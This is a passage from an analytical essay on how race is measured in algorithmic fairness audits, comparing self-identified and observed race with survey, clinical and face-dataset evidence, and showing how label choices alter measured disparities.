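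Most fairness audits look for discrimination, which the last column of the table lists beside observed race and phenotype, but auditors prefer self-classified labels. Hanna and colleagues argue that a measure of race that doesn't match the process under study can misstate a disparity or miss part of it. However, they base their pairings on reasoning about how each kind of inequality works, and they say only that a dimension "may be appropriate" for an outcome. Self-classification could still work well in a study of discrimination if it nearly always matched the race that other people perceive.

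### How often the labels agree

Much of the American evidence comes from the 1979 National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 people who were 14 to 22 when it began. Respondents described their own origins in 1979 and their own race in 2002. In 17 rounds between 1979 and 1998, the interviewer also marked each respondent as Black, White or Other at the end of the interview, without instructions on how to decide.

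Saperstein and Penner (2012), in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, found that interviewers gave 20% of respondents a different racial label at least once. From one round to the next, 6% of labels changed. Some of these changes must be clerical errors, but interviewers also recorded gender, and that changed only 0.27% of the time. Among people whose racial label changed, a third had only one label that differed from their usual one, which looks like a slip, but 30% had five or more.

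The changes were very unevenly spread, as figures in Saperstein and Penner (2016), *Still Searching for a True Race?*, make clear.

| Respondents | Number | Share whose interviewer label changed at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a Hispanic origin in 1979 | 1,976 | 87% |
| Did not report a Hispanic origin in 1979 | 10,520 | 8% |
| Born outside the United States | 868 | 70% |
| Born in the United States | 11,736 | 17% |
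| Changed their own answer between 1979 and 2002 | 1,544 | 45% |
| Kept the same answer | 6,090 | 18% |

Hispanic respondents made up 16% of the sample but about two-thirds of those whose label changed. These percentages compare interviewers' labels with one another rather than with the respondent's own, but inconsistency among interviewers limits how closely their labels can match self-classification. If interviewers mark a man White one year and Other the next, at least one of those labels must differ from any single race he chose for himself.

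The interviewers had no Hispanic box, which may explain why some labels changed. Saperstein and Penner doubt that adding one would have made the labels stable, since the boundaries between White and Hispanic, or Black and Hispanic, are unclear. They point out that interviewers in Add Health, a later survey of adolescents, had more categories, and 4.5% of their labels still changed between two rounds. But Add Health had no Hispanic box either, so it doesn't show whether adding one would make labels stable.

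Even researchers who agree on the category "Hispanic" can disagree about who belongs in it. The 1979 survey began with a 1978 household screening that labeled people Hispanic based on either their family origins or a combination of a Spanish surname and Spanish spoken at home. Of the 1,437 respondents the survey weighted as Hispanic because of that screening, only 467 (32%) also gave answers that counted as Hispanic in both 1979 and 2002.

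The screening label shows that a race column may not be self-identified. Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026) explain in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research* that the survey's guide recommends this label and that every extract of the data includes it by default. Yet survey staff assigned it using a mixture of observation, the father's race, language and surnames, and they were instructed to code people of Filipino descent as Hispanic. Its third category is "non-Black, non-Hispanic", which many researchers have renamed "White".

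According to Hanna and colleagues, Roth cites studies in which people's self-identification differed from the race on their medical records or death certificates. Roth's scheme recommends self-classification for vital statistics, which is a problem for death certificates because someone else fills them in. A death rate for American Indians, for example, may be the number of deaths that other people classified as American Indian divided by the number of people who classified themselves that way.

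The gap between self-classification and observed race depends heavily on the group. Among respondents who reported no Hispanic origin, 92% got the same label from every interviewer who recorded one, over as many as 17 interviews. That consistency is reassuring for an audit that compares non-Hispanic Black and White borrowers, although interviewers can agree with each other and still disagree with the borrower. It is not reassuring for an audit of how a lender treats Hispanic borrowers whose looks vary as much as their answers do.

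### Does prison change a person's race?

The studies of jail and welfare that Benthall and Haynes cite use the same survey. Saperstein and Penner argue that race is partly an outcome of inequality as well as a cause of it. Controlling for earlier race, they found that people who lost their jobs were more likely to identify as Black afterwards, and interviewers were more likely to classify them as Black. People who married were more likely to identify as White and to be classified as White. In the UCI News interview *Andrew Penner* (2009), Penner said that among people whom interviewers had classified as White the year before, 10% of those in prison were no longer classified as White, compared with 4% of those not in prison.

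They think stereotypes explain the pattern. Interviewers chose a label only after hearing about a respondent's income, schooling, work and marriage, so a man's unemployment could influence how they classified him. If successful people are reclassified as White and unsuccessful people as Black, these changes would make the gap between the groups look wider and seem to confirm the stereotype.

Hannon and DeFina (2015) concluded in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?* that the evidence on incarceration should be reexamined. In a 2016 comment with Rory Kramer, they argued that random measurement error could produce the whole pattern even if nobody's race ever changed.

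An invented example shows how. Suppose interviewers meet the same 1,000 Black people, 20% of them unemployed, and 1,000 non-Black people, 10% of them unemployed, in two successive years. In the first year they mislabel 2% of each group by accident, and in the second year they label everyone correctly. The people labeled non-Black in the first year are then 980 non-Black people and 20 Black people. Of these, 4 of the 102 unemployed people (3.9%) are labeled Black the next year, compared with 16 of the 898 employed people (1.8%). Unemployment appears to double a person's chance of becoming Black, but the labels changed only because the interviewers corrected their mistakes, and the Black people they had mislabeled were more often unemployed than the non-Black people.

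Kramer, DeFina and Hannon ran a version of this on the survey data. They treated people's 2002 answers as true, copied them back to 1979, and switched 1.6% of the copies at random between Black and non-Black, matching the share of people who had switched in the real data. In this artificial dataset, unemployment and poverty still "predicted" a change of race.

In their reply, Saperstein and Penner object that this puts all the error in the earlier answer. They divided the same amount of error between the two answers and ran 1,000 simulations. The table gives the share of simulations in which random error alone produced an association at least as strong as the observed one. A low share means that error alone is unlikely to explain the association.

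| | Identifies as Black | Identifies as White | Interviewer says Black | Interviewer says White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | 2% | 4% | 54% | 2% |
| Poverty | 3% | under 1% | 61% | under 1% |
| Incarceration | 44% | 5% | 43% | 7% |
| Welfare | 48% | 94% | 14% | 26% |

Saperstein and Penner conclude that the critique does not show that error is the only reason for their results. This conclusion is fair for unemployment and poverty, at least where the outcome is identifying as Black or White, or looking White to an interviewer. But random error easily accounts for every result in the "Interviewer says Black" column, and it also accounts for the link between prison and identifying as Black. When Saperstein and Penner tested each misfortune separately instead of all together, 10 of the 16 results were below 5%, so the number below that threshold depends somewhat on the model.

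They also removed isolated odd labels, such as a single "Other" with two "White" labels on each side. These accounted for about 22% of the changes, and the results without them were similar.

Another test in the same reply challenges the original claim more strongly. It compares each person with themselves at other times, so fixed differences between people, including a "true" race if there is one, can't explain the results. In this comparison, incarceration lowered the chance that an interviewer would mark someone White by 0.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. It lowered the chance that people would identify as White by 4.7 points, which was statistically significant. Almost all of that drop came from people who had reported an American Indian, Hispanic or multiracial background, among whom the drop was 15.2 points. Among everyone else it was 0.7 points and not significant.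 Saperstein and Penner warn that most of these models have too little data to detect small effects, and the 0.7-point drop could be such an effect.

Other critics, led by the sociologist Richard Alba, had predicted something like this. They wrote, in a passage that the Russell Sage Foundation quotes, that "non-Hispanic whites and blacks exhibit very little fluidity". Saperstein and Penner accept that label changes are concentrated in particular groups. But they think that status shifts everyone's chance of being taken for White or Black by a few percentage points, and that this changes the label only of people already near a boundary.

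The best support for the claim is an experiment, because it doesn't depend on records from earlier years. Saperstein and Penner worked with psychologists who showed people faces and had them choose "white" or "black" with a computer mouse. The same face appeared sometimes above a business suit and sometimes above a janitor's coveralls, and the clothes affected which race people chose. Even when people chose "white" for a face above coveralls, they moved the cursor closer to the "black" box on the way than they did for the same face above a suit.

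Clothes and other signs of status can affect the race people assign to a stranger in a quick judgment. The evidence that prison or unemployment changes the race of an ordinary non-Hispanic respondent is much weaker. Critics of race labels overstate the survey's findings when they cite racial fluidity as if it applied equally to everyone.

### Changing answers and reasons to change them

People's own answers also vary without any major change in their lives. Harris and Sim (2002), in *Who Is Multiracial?*, found that about 12% of adolescents in Add Health gave inconsistent answers to nearly identical questions about race. The context in which they answered affected which single race they chose.

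Over longer periods, how stable the answers look depends on which categories are compared. Between 1979 and 2002, only 1.6% of respondents in the youth survey switched between Black and non-Black, but 20% (1,544 of the 7,634 with usable answers in both years) changed their self-identification in some way. Part of that 20% comes from a change in the questions. In 1979, people chose from 28 origins, such as "English" and "Cuban". White was not an option, so researchers had to count the European origins as White. In 2002, the survey used the census categories.

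In *America's Churning Races*, a much larger study, Liebler, Porter and colleagues (2017) compared the same individuals' answers to the 2000 and 2010 censuses. They traced changes in reported race and Hispanic origin for every group the federal government recognizes, and they describe these changes as a part of population change that studies using race usually leave out. A group can grow or shrink between censuses because people change their answers, even without births, deaths or migration.

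Changes in self-identification are sometimes related to people's economic circumstances. Saperstein and Penner studied 1,398 people who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979 to see who still identified as Hispanic in 2002. The odds of still doing so were about 36% higher for those who had been through long-term unemployment and about 46% higher for those who had received welfare. The pattern also held among 782 people with a parent or paternal grandfather born in a Spanish-speaking country, so it does not depend only on who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979. When people with above-average incomes stop calling themselves Hispanic, the average income of Hispanics falls even though no one has become poorer, which can distort comparisons between groups.

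People sometimes have a reason to choose one racial label over another, and the classic American case is passing. Anatole Broyard, a book critic for the *New York Times*, cut himself off from his Louisiana Creole family to live as a White man. A form that asked for his race would have recorded him as White, which was the answer that served him and also how most people saw him.

A recent test of face recognition software in Brazil raises the possibility of an incentive in the other direction. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) collected 547,519 video frames of 5,103 elected politicians, along with official portraits, and labeled them with the race or color the politicians had declared in electoral records. The labels use the Brazilian census categories, which are white, black, indigenous, yellow (the census term for people of East Asian descent) and *parda*. *Parda* covers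 45.3% of the population and has no exact English equivalent. It is often translated as "mixed-race", but the researchers avoid that term because the category rests on appearance and social perception, and two people of the same descent may legitimately declare different colors.

Diano and colleagues present the self-declared labels as an advantage over earlier datasets, whose labels often came from annotators or software. They also caution that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what politicians declare. If money or places on a ballot depend on a category, some candidates have a reason to claim it, and their parties may too. The paper gives no estimate of how many candidates have done so.

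The software identified almost everyone correctly in clear images. In the worst images, it ranked the right person first only 19.1% of the time, doing best on white politicians and worst on yellow and indigenous ones. Results for black and *parda* politicians were very similar, so declarations that moved between those two categories would hardly change the results. A white-looking candidate who declared himself *parda* would affect them more, because face recognition uses only the image.

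One could check for this by comparing the same politicians' declarations before and after a change in the funding rules. A sudden shift toward the favored category would suggest that incentives play a part, though some candidates might sincerely reconsider their color when everyone is discussing it. Independent ratings of their portraits would help separate these explanations.

Status also influences how observers classify people by race. Saperstein and Penner cite research by the sociologist Edward Telles, who found that Brazilian interviewers were more likely to "whiten" dark-skinned people of high status than those people were to whiten themselves.

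### The case for self-classification

If self-classification were a very poor measure of race, it should do badly at predicting unequal outcomes. Howell and Emerson (2017), in *So What "Should" We Use?*, put this to the test with a national survey from 2006 that interviewed people at home and deliberately included extra Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. They compared five ways of measuring race by how well each predicted household income, education and self-rated health. Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality*, a short account of the study, describes the five:

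- the census classification, with seven categories and Hispanic origin kept separate from race
- the same classification with Hispanic added as a race
- a "pentagon" of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American
- a three-way division into Whites, "Honorary Whites" and a "Collective Black"
- a skin-color rating

Howell and Emerson used the Vuong test, which compares two statistical models when neither is a special case of the other. For each person i, one takes the logarithm of the probability that the first model gave to that person's actual outcome, and subtracts the same quantity for the second model. Call the difference mᵢ. The test statistic is

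V = √n × (average of mᵢ) / (standard deviation of mᵢ),

where n is the number of people. A large positive value favors the first model, and a large negative value favors the second.

The pentagon performed best overall and skin color performed worst. Hanna and colleagues describe the pentagon as a measure of self-identified race, so the result seems to support auditors who rely on such labels. It shows that five broad categories carry information about inequality, and that replacing them with a skin-tone rating would have lost some of it.

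But the study mainly compared ways of grouping people. None of its five measures was observed race, meaning the race an interviewer or a landlord would have assigned. So although the pentagon outperformed the census classification, the study can't show that self-classification is better than observation. A measure can also predict income well without revealing why incomes differ. Self-classified race may reflect family wealth, schooling, immigration history and past discrimination all at once, which makes it useful for describing inequality but less useful for finding out whether a particular employer turns people away because of how they look.

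Contexts overstates the result when it suggests that inequality is tied to racial group membership rather than appearance. Skin color ranked last as a replacement for racial categories, but it could still make a difference among people in the same category. Comparing one measure with another would not reveal that difference.

Williams-Baron and Saperstein ran the contest that was missing. They returned to the 1979 youth survey, which has both self-classification and observed race, and tried 29 ways of coding its four race measures. They compared how well each one accounted for wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for women and men, which makes ten comparisons. Their scores reward a model for fitting the data and penalize it for complexity. With k for the number of estimated quantities, n for the number of people and L for the likelihood of the data under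 the model, the two scores are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

and lower is better in both cases. With samples of 3,554 to 6,403 people, BIC charges more than eight points for every extra category, while AIC charges two.

Self-classification had the best AIC in all ten comparisons, but observed race had the best BIC in seven. Much of the difference arises because BIC penalizes extra variables more heavily. The best self-classified versions often used 17 or 18 variables for detailed origins such as Puerto Rican, German and Irish, whereas the interviewers' labels needed only one or two. Williams-Baron and Saperstein found no single best measure of race. They prefer AIC for their purpose because BIC assumes that one of the models being compared is the true one.

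They also disagree with Howell and Emerson about categories. Versions that put all Hispanic respondents into one group, as the pentagon does, were rarely the best. The two studies used different outcomes, and the youth survey covers only people born between 1957 and 1965, so neither result refutes the other. Self-classification is informative in both studies, but the newer one suggests that it is more informative when people can name a particular origin, which most of the forms behind audit data do not allow.

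For depression, even the best of these measures accounted for less than 2% of the variation between people, so it predicts very little about an individual.

The more important result for auditors came from using self-classification and observed race together. This improved AIC over the best single measure by 5 to 31 points in eight of the ten comparisons, and by only one or two points in the other two. Differences of ten or more count as very strong evidence. For example, a model using only self-classification predicted that 29.2% of women who identified as Black had been suspended or expelled from school. Adding interviewers' labels lowered that figure to 21.9%, and part of the association moved to whether interviewers always saw a woman as Black. Williams-Baron and Saperstein take this as a sign that teachers' perceptions of students' race affect whom schools punish.

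That is plausible, but the interviewers were not the teachers, and they recorded most of their labels after the suspensions. The wage comparisons have another weakness, because interviewers heard about people's jobs and incomes before recording their race. If status affects observed race, as Saperstein has long argued, some of the label's extra predictive power comes from the inequality it is supposed to explain. A survey that had interviewers record race before asking any questions would avoid this.

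## People whom the categories merge, split or leave out

Even accurately recorded answers about race and ethnicity can produce misleading groups, because the form's boxes don't suit everyone and analysts often reduce the answers to fewer categories before an audit. This most affects people who tick more than one box, people who find no box that fits, and small groups that share a box with much larger ones.

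### Turning several answers into one

Most fairness methods put each person in exactly one group, so someone has to decide how to handle a borrower who ticks both White and Black. In a hypothetical example, a lender refuses 200 of the 1,000 applicants who tick only White (20%), 80 of the 200 who tick only Black (40%), and 22 of the 100 who tick both (22%).

| What the auditor does with people who tick both | White refusal rate | Black refusal rate | Gap |
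| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves them out, or gives them their own group | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points |
| Counts them as White | 20.2% | 40.0% | 19.8 points |
| Counts them as Black | 20.0% | 34.0% | 14.0 points |
| Counts them in both groups | 20.2% | 34.0% | 13.8 points |

The gap ranges from about 14 to 20 points depending on the rule, although the lender's decisions are the same. Most of these rules have some merit. For example, counting people in both groups respects their answers, and counting them as Black makes sense if lenders tend to see them that way.

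Researchers seldom say which rule they used. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Of the 24 papers that used specific racial categories, only three disclosed how they classified multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one put them under "other", and one excluded them. Abdu and colleagues warn that the freedom to choose a rule leaves room for manipulation. They don't report any case of it, but a lender in the example above could choose the rule that gives the smaller gap.

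Hispanic origin raises the same problem when records store it separately from race. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), which uses hospital records from Stanford, counts patients as Hispanic if their recorded ethnicity is Hispanic and otherwise uses their recorded race. A Black Dominican patient would therefore be counted as Hispanic and not as Black. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that a single Latino category hides Afro-Latinos, who can face anti-Black discrimination from other Latinos as well as from White people. If a hospital treated all Black patients worse, the 2019 paper's rule would count part of the harm in the Hispanic average, where the results of lighter-skinned patients would make it harder to see.

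Overlapping labels can also distort comparisons with official statistics. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of fictional American workers in 41 occupations. The models could give each worker any combination of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, but they gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of workers. In figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, Hispanic workers also count under their race, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. Van der Linden and colleagues estimate the overlap in each occupation as

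max(0, White + Black + Asian + Hispanic − 100),

and find that the models fell 10 to 40 percentage points short of it. They call this a gap in "multi-race" representation, but they explain in an appendix that most of the overlap comes from Hispanic workers who also report a race. It says little about people who are both Black and White.

The overlap also complicates the main finding, that the models underrepresent White workers by 31 points. Suppose an occupation has 60 White workers who are not Hispanic, 20 who are both White and Hispanic, and 20 who are Black. In official figures, 80% of them would be White. A model that reproduced this workforce exactly but labeled the Hispanic workers only as Hispanic would appear to underrepresent White workers by 20 points. This difference in labeling could account for some of the 31 points. It can't explain why the models overrepresent Hispanic workers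 by 17 points, though, and it probably explains little of the 9-point shortfall in Black workers.

### What a broad group hides

Suppose a medical algorithm makes errors for 10% of one group of Asian patients and 30% of another, and the first group makes up 80% of all Asian patients. The error rate for Asian patients as a whole is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

If the error rate for White patients is 12%, an auditor will report a gap of two percentage points between White and Asian patients. But most Asian patients get better results than White patients, while one in five belongs to a group with an error rate two and a half times that of White patients.

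In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) looked for differences of this kind in 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. Patients had reported their own race, some with a broad answer such as "Asian" and others with a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". This gave four broad groups and 26 narrow ones, counting the people who gave only a broad answer as a narrow group of their own. The researchers tested two established clinical scores and three models trained on the hospital's data. The models predicted whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would return within 72 hours.

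The researchers measured the models' performance in four ways for each of the three outcomes, making 12 comparisons. In nine of them, performance varied more among the narrow groups within a broad group, on average, than among the four broad groups, and in some cases more than twice as much. Small groups give noisier results, which alone could have produced this pattern. The researchers therefore shrank the broad groups to a similar size and repeated the comparisons, and they found the same pattern in the same nine.

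The hospital's coding scheme counts Brazilian patients as White. The hospital admitted them less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed a larger share of their admissions. Among Hispanic patients, the model predicted admission less well for Colombians and Mexicans than for the group as a whole, and better for Salvadorans.

Some of these differences reflect how often each group had the outcome rather than a failure of the score. One of the four measures, the area under the precision-recall curve, tends to be higher in groups where the outcome is more common, even if the score works equally well for everyone. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will usually perform better for some than for others. But Movva and colleagues also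 found significant differences on a measure that does not depend on how common the outcome is.

The researchers found a more specific problem in the triage scores, from 1 to 5, that nurses give patients on arrival. If nurses scored everyone consistently by risk, patients with the same score should face the same risk whatever their group. But in three of the four broad groups, the link between triage score and death or intensive care differed among the narrower groups. The broad categories would have hidden this difference. It doesn't show that the nurses were biased, but it gives the hospital something specific to investigate.

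The comparison covers a single hospital and has two other limits. It gives each narrow group the same weight, so 1,466 visits by Brazilian patients count as much as 224,969 visits by patients who answered only "White". Also, in 92% of visits by White patients and 83% of visits by Black patients, the patient gave only the broad answer, so finer categories will reveal little about the patients in those visits.

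Recorded categories other than race can also miss large differences. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares how a model that detects enlarged hearts performs on groups found by an algorithm and on groups based on recorded information. The model's accuracy for a group differed significantly from its accuracy for other patients in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones.

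### How finely to divide people

The case for narrow categories runs into a problem of sample size. If an algorithm makes errors for a share p of n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 50 people and a measured error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Halving that margin requires four times as many people.

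Even very large datasets contain too few cases from some groups. Cuban patients made 779 of the visits in the Boston data. About 6% of all visits ended in death or intensive care, which would be about 47 of the Cuban visits. An auditor can use only those 47 to estimate how often the model misses Cuban patients who die or need intensive care, which brings the margin of error back to about 11 points.

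Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an algorithm treated 26 groups identically, and an auditor ran an independent test on each at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference would be 74%. Movva and colleagues guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The correction also makes real problems in small groups harder to detect.

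Large differences in error rates can be detected even in small groups. If an algorithm has a 10% error rate for one group of 200 Asian patients and a 30% rate for another group of 50, the difference is 20 points with a margin of error of about 13, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But finding no significant difference for a group of 50 doesn't show that the algorithm works equally well for them. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) recommend reporting results for small groups together with their uncertainty, which seems better than hiding the groups or presenting their error rates as exact.

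### People who end up in "Other", or nowhere

Fairness researchers have mostly removed small racial groups from their data. Simson and colleagues examined 69 publications that used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, 59 of which gave enough information to reconstruct how they handled race. Of these, 38 discarded some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six categories. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained. Only the publication that kept all six categories had separate groups for Asian and Native American defendants.

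Small sample sizes can justify some of this. In tests that Mickel ran on the same data, every model was 100% accurate for both Asian and Native American defendants, which almost certainly means that the test set had only a handful of each. But leaving a group out of one calculation because it is too small is different from leaving it out of the paper, because readers who see only two groups may not realize that the dataset contains almost no information about anyone else.

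Merging small groups keeps everyone in the data, but an average for "Other" is hard to interpret. Mickel thinks Pacific Islanders, who have no COMPAS category, were probably recorded as "Other". If the score worked badly for them and well for everyone else in that group, the average might look unremarkable. People of Middle Eastern or North African origin were probably recorded as Caucasian, so an auditor can't tell which records are theirs.

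People with no race label may differ from everyone else in ways that matter. In the Stanford data, a small group of patients whose race was unknown had a higher death rate. Abdu and colleagues quote a paper whose most significant difference was between people labeled "Unknown" and the rest. Its authors set the result aside because "Unknown" is not a meaningful racial group. That is true, but a missing label can still be informative. In a hospital, for instance, patients who arrive too ill to answer questions may also be more likely to die, so an auditor who drops them could make a system look safer than it is.

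### Which lists researchers choose, and why

In Abdu and colleagues' sample, the 24 papers with specific categories used 14 different lists between them. Eleven papers compared Black and White people, three compared White and non-White people, and two compared Black and non-Black people. Eight used more than two races, and two used skin tone in place of race. Some papers are counted more than once because they used several lists. One paper gave results for seven categories, then five, then two, without explaining why.

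None of the papers used the exact census list, so the complaint that fairness researchers simply inherit the government's categories is only partly right. Researchers borrow many of the names, but Abdu and colleagues argue that computer science conventions influence the categories just as much. For example, some fairness algorithms accept only two groups, so their users must reduce any longer list to two.

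Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their categories, including 9 of the 24 that used specific categories. They cited the setting being studied, earlier research, the available data or the limits of their methods. One paper had no data on any sensitive characteristic, so its authors used the first yes-or-no variable in the dataset instead.

A single researcher coded all 60 papers. The sample ends in 2020, so it may not describe current practice. Simson and colleagues' main sample is nearly as old, but they also looked at papers from 2023 and found that data practices had largely stayed the same.

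The choice of groups to compare can change which algorithm looks fairest. Simson and colleagues found that nine papers had used one dataset, about a Portuguese bank's customers, in seven different ways. They ran 13 models on each version and compared the rankings. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. Rankings by fairness had an average correlation of only 0.04, so the ranking in one version was almost no help in predicting the ranking in another. The groups were based on age, job and marital status, so the study suggests that the choice of racial categories could matter but doesn't measure its effect.

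Mickel trained models on different combinations of the COMPAS racial groups, without using race as an input. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, while accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8% to 64.7%. Mickel takes this as evidence that the choice of categories has real effects on people. But the published percentages imply that the test set had only about 102 Hispanic defendants, so the highest and lowest accuracy for that group differ by only three correct predictions.

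The results for Black defendants are more substantial. Among those who did not reoffend, the share wrongly predicted to do so ranged from 34.8% when Mickel trained the model on White and Hispanic defendants to 41.6% when she trained it on Black and Hispanic defendants, a difference of about 21 people. This shows that the make-up of the training data matters, but not that the names of the categories do. A developer who trained on everyone and changed only the labels would get the same predictions, because the labels are not an input to the model.

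Mickel proposes CIRCSheets, a set of questions for developers to answer when they release a dataset or model. The questions include who decided each person's race, whether people could choose more than one category, and which groups the list of categories might hide. When Mickel answered them for COMPAS, many of the answers were unknown. Mickel developed the questions in conversation with academics in Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology, but did not test whether developers who answer them choose better categories. Even so, an auditor would learn from the answers which row of the lender's table applies.

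### One list, four versions of "White"

Even if everyone adopted the same list, the categories might not contain the same kinds of people. In Australia, for instance, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether racial categories had the same meaning across four datasets of face photographs (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW). All four are used to check face-analysis software for bias, and all sort people into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, though sometimes under slightly different names.

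Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset to predict the race label from the face. They reasoned that each classifier would learn the rules its dataset's annotators had followed, so disagreements between classifiers would reveal differences between the rules. All four were less accurate on the other datasets than on their own. The BFW classifier's accuracy fell the most, from 90% to an average of 72%, perhaps because BFW's 20,000 photographs show only 800 people. The FairFace classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 81%.

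They then measured how far the four classifiers agreed with one another, using Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the observed agreement between pairs of classifiers, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If pairs agreed 85% of the time and the expected agreement were 25%, kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Khan and Fu mostly compare scores with each other, because a single score is hard to interpret.

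Averaged over the four datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labeled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, about 0.65 for South Asian and about 0.62 for White. The lowest score for any category was 0.44, for White faces in FairFace. In the two datasets with several photographs of each person, the classifiers kept disagreeing about the same people, so the disagreements were not just random.

Khan and Fu suspected that the high agreement on Black faces came from a narrow selection. To investigate, they collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, with two groups from distant parts of each region.

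| Ethnic group | Faces | Agreement (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans and Icelanders, but often disagreed about Filipinos, Sardinians and the Baloch, a people of Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode racial stereotypes and exclude ethnic groups that don't match them. The samples are too small for precise rankings, but the difference between Gambians and Ethiopians is large enough to be hard to dismiss. A dataset with equal numbers of Black and White faces could still contain very few that look Ethiopian, and software that passed a test on it might work badly for Ethiopians. Khan and Fu did not test this directly,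 because they did not measure face recognition errors for each ethnic group.

It is less clear that the datasets' annotators followed conflicting rules. To distinguish conflicting rules from gaps in the data, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each. Except for LAOFIW, classifiers from the same dataset agreed more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite having only a third as many photographs to learn from. Khan and Fu interpret this as evidence of conflicting rules. But the three parts of a dataset also contain similar faces and photographs, so their classifiers would tend to make the same guesses about an unfamiliar face. A better test would have the annotators of all four datasets label the same photographs.

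*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) also found that some categories are harder for people to recognize than others. Raters looked at faces from eight image generators and chose a race from six categories or "other". They were less accurate for Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces. The study measured accuracy against the race named in the prompt because the pictures did not show real people.

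Annotators assigned the labels in Khan and Fu's four datasets, so the results are evidence about the categories and how observers apply them. They don't show that self-identified labels are unreliable. A Sardinian woman filling in an American form might tick White without hesitation, even if four classifiers don't all give her photograph the same label.

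## How the choice of label changes a measured disparity

An auditor who relies on self-identified race labels can understate a gap, overstate it, or find one where the lender treated everyone alike. Which of these happens depends on how people's self-identification relates to whatever the lender responds to.

### When treatment depends on observed race

Suppose loan officers refuse 40% of the applicants they perceive as Black and 20% of everyone else, a true gap of 20 percentage points. The auditor has only each applicant's self-identified race, not a record of how the officers perceived them.

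Let S be 1 for applicants who ticked "Black" and 0 for the rest. Let O be 1 for those the officers took to be Black, and let Y be 1 for a refusal. The key assumption is that the outcome depends on S only through O, so two applicants whom the officers see the same way face the same chance of refusal whatever they ticked. The refusal rate for people who gave answer s is then a weighted average of the officers' two rates:

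P(Y = 1 | S = s) = P(Y = 1 | O = 1) × P(O = 1 | S = s) + P(Y = 1 | O = 0) × P(O = 0 | S = s).

Subtracting the rate for S = 0 from the rate for S = 1 leaves

measured gap = true gap × [P(O = 1 | S = 1) − P(O = 1 | S = 0)].

The bracketed term equals 1 if the officers' perception always matches the applicant's answer. Any mismatch makes the term smaller and shrinks the measured gap, which statisticians call attenuation. The table shows two cases with illustrative figures.

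| | Answers match perception well | Answers match perception badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticked the box and seen as a member of the group | 90% | 40% |
| Did not tick the box but seen as a member | 5% | 1% |
| Refusal rate, ticked the box | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| Refusal rate, did not tick the box | 21.0% | 20.2% |
| Measured gap | 17.0 points | 7.8 points |

The officers behave identically in both columns. The first column might describe Black applicants. The second might describe a group whose members strangers often assign to a different group, as the youth survey's interviewers did with many Hispanic respondents. An auditor who investigates only gaps of 10 points or more would flag the lender only in the first case.

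In principle, the auditor can correct for the shrinkage. If a small follow-up study estimated the bracketed term at 0.39, dividing 7.8 by 0.39 would recover the 20-point gap. But the division also enlarges sampling error, so a 3-point margin of error on the measured gap becomes nearly 8 points on the corrected one.

All this matters only if decision-makers do respond to observed race. The best evidence comes from police stops. Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, studied 54,170 drivers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas whom officers had recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. All three state patrols confirmed that officers record race as they perceive it. The test compares each driver only with themselves:

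y = α + βX + δr + ε,

where y is 1 if the officer searched the driver at that stop, α is a constant for each driver, X covers things that vary between stops, such as place and time, and r is 1 if the officer recorded the driver as Hispanic. The estimate of δ was 0.4 percentage points. That is about a quarter of the average search rate, which was only 1.7%. Controlling for the place, the time and the individual officer made little difference.

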